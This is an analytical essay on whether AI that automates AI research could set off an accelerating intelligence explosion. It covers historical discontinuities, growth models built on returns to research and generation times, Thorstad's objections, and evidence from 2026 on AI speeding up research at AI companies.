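These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. That is too high an estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with big discontinuities and guessed that about four, or 8 per cent, would meet the stricter standard. It suggests that even this may be too high.

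Some jumps happened because gradual progress crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't cross the Atlantic. Planes kept getting faster while their range increased, so when one made the crossing in 1919, it travelled about four times as fast as the liners. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

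AGI might cause a similar jump. An AI system that can do 95 per cent of a researcher's job still has to wait for a person to do the rest, and that delay disappears once it can do the whole job. *AGI is not a milestone* argues instead that no level of capability has special significance, and rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons. This is plausible for the economy as a whole, since different jobs would become fully automatable at different times. It is less convincing for AI research, where crossing a threshold in one field could speed up all later progress in AI.

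Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in overall performance. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for single features and 0.7 for the other trends. Engineers can sometimes improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the *Great Eastern*, a huge ship, lost money for years. General intelligence requires many abilities at once, so this kind of jump seems less likely for AGI.

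The study included two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate on ImageNet, and neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The famous 2012 network was only a few years ahead of the ImageNet trend, which was very short. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says that it has seen no convincing reason to think large jumps are more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are rare, but that the question remains open.

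Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. If a company made five years of progress in a week, most people would call that an extraordinary breakthrough, but AI Impacts would not count it. The study is therefore good evidence that century-sized jumps are rare, but it provides little evidence about smaller jumps that would still leave governments and safety researchers unprepared.

### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

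In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known language model trained by trial and error to reason before answering. Such "reasoning models" were much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it possible to compare models over several years. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. An update with data to September 2026 put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

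If the earlier rate had continued from GPT-4, the scores would have been lower:

| Model | Date | Actual score | Score at 8 points a year from GPT-4 | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 126 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 140 | About 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 145 | About 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 154 | About 20 months |

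AI's lead over the old trend kept growing. A one-time jump would have produced a fixed lead, so the main change was in the rate of progress. That rate has since stayed fairly steady. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimates for the whole period since 2024.

Similarly, AI Impacts found no clear jump in the number of books produced after the invention of the printing press, but the time it took for production to double fell from 104 years to 43. But sharp changes in rate occurred in 15 of the 38 trends the group studied, and in 14 of those, at least one coincided with a jump.

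Reasoning models may not have caused the change in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the change happened in April 2024, five months before the preview of o1, although an estimate based on a few top scores could easily be wrong by that much. Companies were also improving their data and spending more on training. The index has no natural unit, so equal gains in points at different levels may not be equal gains in usefulness. Many of its tests also have definite answers, which suit reasoning models best.

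Reasoning models were a breakthrough in the ordinary sense, since they gave companies a new way to turn compute into better results. But researchers already knew that language models did better when they wrote out their steps, and DeepMind had used trial and error to train AlphaGo years earlier. The advance also spread quickly, much as Hanson would have expected. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1 and published its method.

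This is evidence that an important new idea can enter AI without an abrupt jump in overall ability, but it is only a partial answer to Byrnes. Reasoning models extended language models that companies already had, and they needed a lot of compute to train and run. Companies would not have to wait for new data centres to use a method that needed very little compute, so its effects could arrive much faster.

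## Under what conditions would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Each improvement in AI software speeds up research by enlarging the AI workforce, but it also slows research down by using up an easy idea. Progress would keep accelerating if the first effect were larger than the second, which in the simplest model happens when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Even then, growth could become infinite only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrank towards zero, which is very unlikely. More plausibly, growth would speed up for a while, settle at a high steady rate and then slow as it ran into limits, though it could still be dangerously fast.

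### The model, one term at a time

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems can do with a given amount of compute, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. Suppose that each researcher raises A by the same percentage every year. If L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive it is, then

dA/dt = δ × L × A

Twice as many researchers would make A grow twice as fast, and a fixed number would keep it growing exponentially for ever.

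This is too optimistic for two reasons. First, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. Raising L to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 accounts for this. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to go twice as fast.

Ideas also get harder to find, since nobody can discover the same thing twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. A second exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly research gets harder. Writing ^ for "to the power of", the equation becomes

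dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

If β is 0.5 and A has risen fourfold, the same researchers now improve it at half the old percentage rate. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth keeps slowing. The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 for technology in general. He suggested that technology has kept growing exponentially because the population has too.

AI researchers differ from human ones because better software directly increases their number. If AI does all the research, and C is the compute available to run it, then

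L = C × A

When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A software-driven intelligence explosion involves no new hardware, so C is fixed and only the last term changes. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

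r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, so doubling the total research ever done on AI software would double the software's efficiency twice. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt after C × A replaces L. That exponent is 1+λ−β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. His threshold is therefore the same, but the two versions of r usually have different values. In the example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, his r is 1.5.

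### Two cases in numbers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the threshold with the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers will need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers will need four and a half months. In this case, each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers required triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

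Now suppose that the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and that each later one again takes 50 per cent more papers than the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The doublings keep getting shorter only if each one takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

More generally, if researchers don't duplicate any work (λ is 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows two of Forethought's cases, in which the first doubling takes a month.

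| Doubling of efficiency | Days needed if r = 0.7 | Days needed if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 300 | About 73 |

If r is 3, all the remaining doublings would take about eight more days. That can't really happen, so before then r would have to fall or the model would have to stop being accurate.

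The left-hand column shows that progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Efficiency rises 32-fold in ten months, which Forethought very roughly compares to a year of improvement in today's leading systems, including the gains from better and more plentiful hardware. The speed of progress also depends on the starting pace, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats as a separate parameter from r.

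Duplicated work also slows the acceleration even if r stays the same. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 3, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last instead of 63 per cent, and the asymptote is nearly five months away instead of less than three. Published estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above 1.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In this model, r above 1 always leads to a vertical asymptote. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how easily one can arise. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that computers create the knowledge that makes computers faster. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge, which is enough to produce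 a vertical asymptote.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that with any exponent above 1, a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, though that time may be long. If the quantity starts out growing at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 a year, an exponent of 2 takes it to infinity after one year. With an exponent of 1.01, it takes a hundred years, and after the first ten the quantity is only 1.7 times as large as exponential growth would have made it. So if r is barely above 1, people might not notice the acceleration for a long time.

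Moravec also found a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, and Ord argues that it deserves much more attention. It happens, for example, if dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A). Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as it gains colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log(A). The number of researchers then squares in each fixed period, growing from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and soon becomes implausibly large.

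This exception is narrow because even a little duplication, or a little more difficulty in finding ideas, would cancel the logarithm. Ord's stronger argument is about something all these equations leave out.

### Generation time

In the equations, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each round of this loop takes the generation time. He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps, although people usually hear a continuous howl.

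If every generation takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, however much each generation improves on the last. Reaching infinity by a given date would take infinitely many generations, since each adds only a finite amount, but only finitely many fit before that date.

A singularity also requires generation times to shrink fast enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, ten of them take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can pass infinitely many points in a finite time.

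If the Zeno condition holds, the size of each generation's improvement hardly matters. The improvements can stay the same size or even shrink, as long as they add up to infinity. But no improvement, however large, can make up for failing the condition. This reverses the usual picture, in which an intelligence explosion comes mainly from larger and larger improvements.

Ord illustrates this with a model based on the work of Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI systems take over the research that keeps Moore's Law going. Each time computing speed doubles, they think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) used different numbers, and its growth reached infinity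 11 years after AI systems matched the world's computer scientists, assumed to number 10,000.

Now add one realistic restriction, that no doubling can take less than three months.

| Computing speed, compared with the start | Date reached with no minimum | Date reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
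| 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 512 times | Year 3.992 | Year 5 |
| 8,192 times | Year 3.9995 | Year 6 |

The two histories are identical for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, the restricted one settles into four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. It is no longer accelerating, but each year would equal eight years of Moore's Law at the original pace. The growth rate depends heavily on the length of the shortest possible cycle. A one-month minimum would allow 4,096-fold growth a year.

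The length of each improvement loop depends on what AI systems are improving. According to Ord, designing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops also make progress. Training could get faster, but it seems very unlikely that it could be shortened without limit.

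A minimum generation time leads to steady exponential growth only if each generation multiplies A by the same factor. If one generation doubled A, the next quadrupled it and the one after that multiplied it by eight, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed three-month cycle, though without a singularity. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible. In that case, an intelligence explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as machines took over the work, and then continue at a faster exponential rate until it approached a ceiling.

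Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the cycle limits how fast AI can improve itself. His model has a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that compares the research ability an improvement adds with the difficulty it adds. An improvement's effects grow each cycle if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the effects can at best double every three months, however many researchers a company adds.

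Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold even if none could alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.6 by copying the other's. Growth would die out in either company alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. Measuring r inside one company could therefore miss feedback through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs.

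Past growth cannot show for certain that a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the process behaves at every later stage. Even a growth rate that rises every month may never lead to one. Rapid progress alone is even weaker evidence, since a company can achieve it by spending more. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much room for acceleration is left.

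### More workers or better ones?

In the standard model, A measures how efficiently AI systems can do research that people could also do. Ord points out that an explosion in A is therefore an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, not of intelligence. It would leave a company with a vast number of AI researchers, each about as able as the first. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more.

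The difference matters because numbers may not make up for ability. Tadepalli notes that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and has built a model in which an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough. Forethought deals with the problem by definition, counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. This keeps the equations simple, but it assumes that some number of extra workers could always match an improvement in ability.

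A labour explosion also might not lead to superintelligence. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks performance may level off on problems where no such check exists, even with unlimited compute. A measure of AI progress could then go to infinity without much happening. For example, an AI system that never made a mistake on the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

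### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume far too much growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines could come close to human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect them to improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his five objections concerns how long r stays above 1, one concerns β, and the other three concern things the model leaves out or takes for granted.

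He first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so those who predict it need extraordinary evidence. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model published in 1960, it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

But population growth also stayed hyperbolic for a very long time. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population over the last million years. Extrapolating to infinity was a mistake, but for most of human history it would have been right to expect growth to speed up. Thorstad's stronger argument is that evidence from one period can't show that high growth will last. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, and r would have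 to stay above 1 for most of them for growth to keep accelerating. David Chalmers supported his prediction of an explosion by comparing Alan Turing's achievements with those of an average person. As Thorstad says, that is a single observation, from a time when nobody had yet made the easiest discoveries in computing.

Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find is about β. He cites a study which found that keeping Moore's Law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. The model already includes this effect, so his objection works only if β is larger than λ, and his example suggests the opposite. An eighteenfold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period. That would make r about 5. This figure is rough, and it can't establish r for software because chips need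 factories as well as ideas. But it shows that research can get much harder without r falling below 1.

The same study does count against Nick Bostrom, who predicted a fast takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had produced each doubling in the power of computers, which amounts to setting β to zero. Thorstad is right that Bostrom misread the history.

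Bottlenecks are a harder problem, because research in the model is a single kind of work that AI can do from start to finish. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Research also needs compute for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that limits on either could slow progress in software.

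Forethought replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the bottlenecks may ease as AI improves. This reply is reasonable for training, but less so for tasks that need a person's approval or a fixed waiting time. Acceleration can continue only if every important step keeps getting faster. Thorstad's objection is therefore a strong argument against endless acceleration but a much weaker one against rapid change, because research going ten times faster would still produce a decade of progress each year.

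Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat when too much energy runs through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are mostly limits on C, which a software-driven explosion already holds fixed. Software must also have a ceiling, since no program can do unlimited work on a finite chip. Burtsev shows that the feedback would stop amplifying itself before reaching that ceiling, because improvements become too hard to find. But in the case where r is 3, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in under three months, so even a ceiling at that level would come too late to give people time to react. Thorstad doesn't estimate the ceiling for software, and nobody knows where it is.

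His last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

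In chess and Go, whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Ord notes that a steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and it is unclear which of the two better represents intelligence. The odds of winning are not a useful measure for weather prediction, where forecasters care about how many days ahead they can predict.

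The better reply is that a labour explosion doesn't need intelligence to rise in proportion to computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. Thorstad's objection is much stronger against the claim that this growing workforce would soon produce machines far more intelligent than people. If each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much computing power as the last, even a millionfold gain in efficiency would allow only six steps.

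## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough?

The feedback is probably not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more chips or staff, but it may be close. By autumn 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and an outside team estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But a rough calculation from September 2026 put the feedback at only about three-fifths of the strength needed for acceleration to continue without those added resources. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, partly because AI companies don't publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient.

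### What the companies report

Anthropic sorts its research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the time staff spend on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. In August 2026 it estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of this work, up from about 1 per cent in March. Claude leads a task if it completes the task itself and people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. As Tadepalli notes, it has published only totals, not the list of tasks or the rating of each, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

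Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, we can't work out from it how much faster the research is going. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people spend time checking Claude's work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This claim, too, is based on the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

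Tests of whole research projects have given mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. But another group's automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

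Measuring how much AI helps individual workers has also become harder. METR ran randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, and later ones seem to have sped them up. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Others now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is a poor measure of how much AI helps.

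METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

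### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from a later METR investigation. Between August and October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

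That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests also have clear answers. METR's overall best guess is that progress has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

The result depends heavily on three models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Todd had suggested in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos's scores might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR is confident that faster growth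 in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

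Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

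Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling due to AI, though according to thezvi it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

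Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That is a reasonable reading of METR's best guess, unless the whole doubling has to come from AI. She also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data don't establish that it will compound. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025, but a single change of rate also fits a one-time speedup that lasts without compounding, like the one around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024.

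### When does acceleration sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic's doubling doesn't meet this definition by itself, because the company was adding compute throughout.

They divide the feedback loop into three links:

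1. More research effort makes software more efficient.
2. More efficient software makes AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output when its input changes by 1 per cent. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1. The first link's strength is r. If AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the workforce, the strengths of the other two links multiply to 1, so r must be above 1. Those two links are likely to be weaker while people still do much of the work. If their strengths multiply to 0.5, for example, r must be above 2.

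Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, which is about a year of progress at recent rates, gains of 9 per cent a point would make research 3.6 times as productive, while gains of 15 per cent would make it 8 times as productive.

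They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the gain per point has been increasing. The newest reports from Anthropic's staff would push it up further. In informal polls, people who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A gain of 15 per cent a point doubles productivity every five points. So if the reports were accurate and the new model was less than five points better than Mythos 5, the feedback would already be strong enough.

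But the reports are hard to reconcile with METR's main result. If research had become 12 times as productive, we would expect Anthropic's progress to have much more than doubled. Perhaps staff overestimate the benefit, or AI helps most with work that was not limiting the company's progress. Either would make the feedback weaker than the polls suggest.

### Estimating r from past data

Nobody has observed a company in which AI does all the research, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research. They compare how fast software efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. If both grew at steady rates, r is the number of times efficiency doubled per year divided by the number of times effort doubled per year.

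For example, one estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level falls to a third each year, which means efficiency doubles 1.58 times a year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, which is 1.2 doublings a year. Dividing 1.58 by 1.2 gives an r of about 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues have collected other published estimates of efficiency, which give very different values of r.

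| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | r, if research staff grow 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training, average over many models | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.8 |

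These sums are only illustrative, since some of the efficiency figures cover earlier years than the staff figure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more careful estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), measuring research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field. Their central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the central value is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas include values well below 1.

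These estimates may be too high, because companies were rapidly adding compute in the same years. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, give small gains with little compute and large gains with a lot. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind. The estimates may also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. Counting authors can bias r in either direction.

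Thorstad's eighteenfold figure for Moore's Law comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in agriculture and drug development has also required more and more research. But an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace could expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

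### A tenfold increase in a year and a half

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan and 21 co-authors published in September 2026, uses Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. The figures average 1.40 for λ, which measures how well extra researchers add to progress, and 1.01 for β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

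The growth rate becomes ten times higher after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. On that assumption, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

This assumes that r stays the same and nothing else holds research back. It also depends on an unusually high λ, above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With r unchanged, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

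The calculation is conservative in one way, because it starts from today's pace. Full automation might make research much faster, since the AI workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it does not account for whether enough computing power would be left for the researchers' experiments.

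### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's model, published in late October 2026, separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If efficiency improved without limit but AI still couldn't do every task, people would be the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad describes. The most research the company could do would then depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At 0, the extra work doesn't help at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, borrowed from a model of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated the elasticity for AI research.

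| Share of research tasks AI can do | Maximum research, elasticity 0 | Maximum research, elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times what people could do alone | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |

If AI learned to do more and more tasks but efficiency stayed the same, the company would have to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks, so research would eventually stop speeding up.

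Tadepalli calculates a ratio like r for each kind of improvement, and both ratios must be above 1. For efficiency, he combines four estimates to get growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 2.4-fold for research staff. Dividing the first by the second as continuous rates (0.92 and 0.86) gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He estimates the ratio at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

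The long-task estimate is fragile because it comes from only 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear goals, unlike much research. But capability has some room for error. The ratio is still about 1.4 with the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for how quickly a longer horizon automates the remaining work, if everything else is unchanged.

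To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs together, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them. In 49 per cent of the draws, both ratios were above 1. In 37 per cent only the capability ratio was, in 7 per cent only the efficiency ratio was, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither was.

The 49 per cent figure isn't an estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and they don't reflect anyone's view of how likely each value is. The data come from past research, in which people did most of the work. The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which would make an explosion less likely, and the possibility of AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to study, which would make one more likely. It assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it doesn't cover what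 would happen after full automation.

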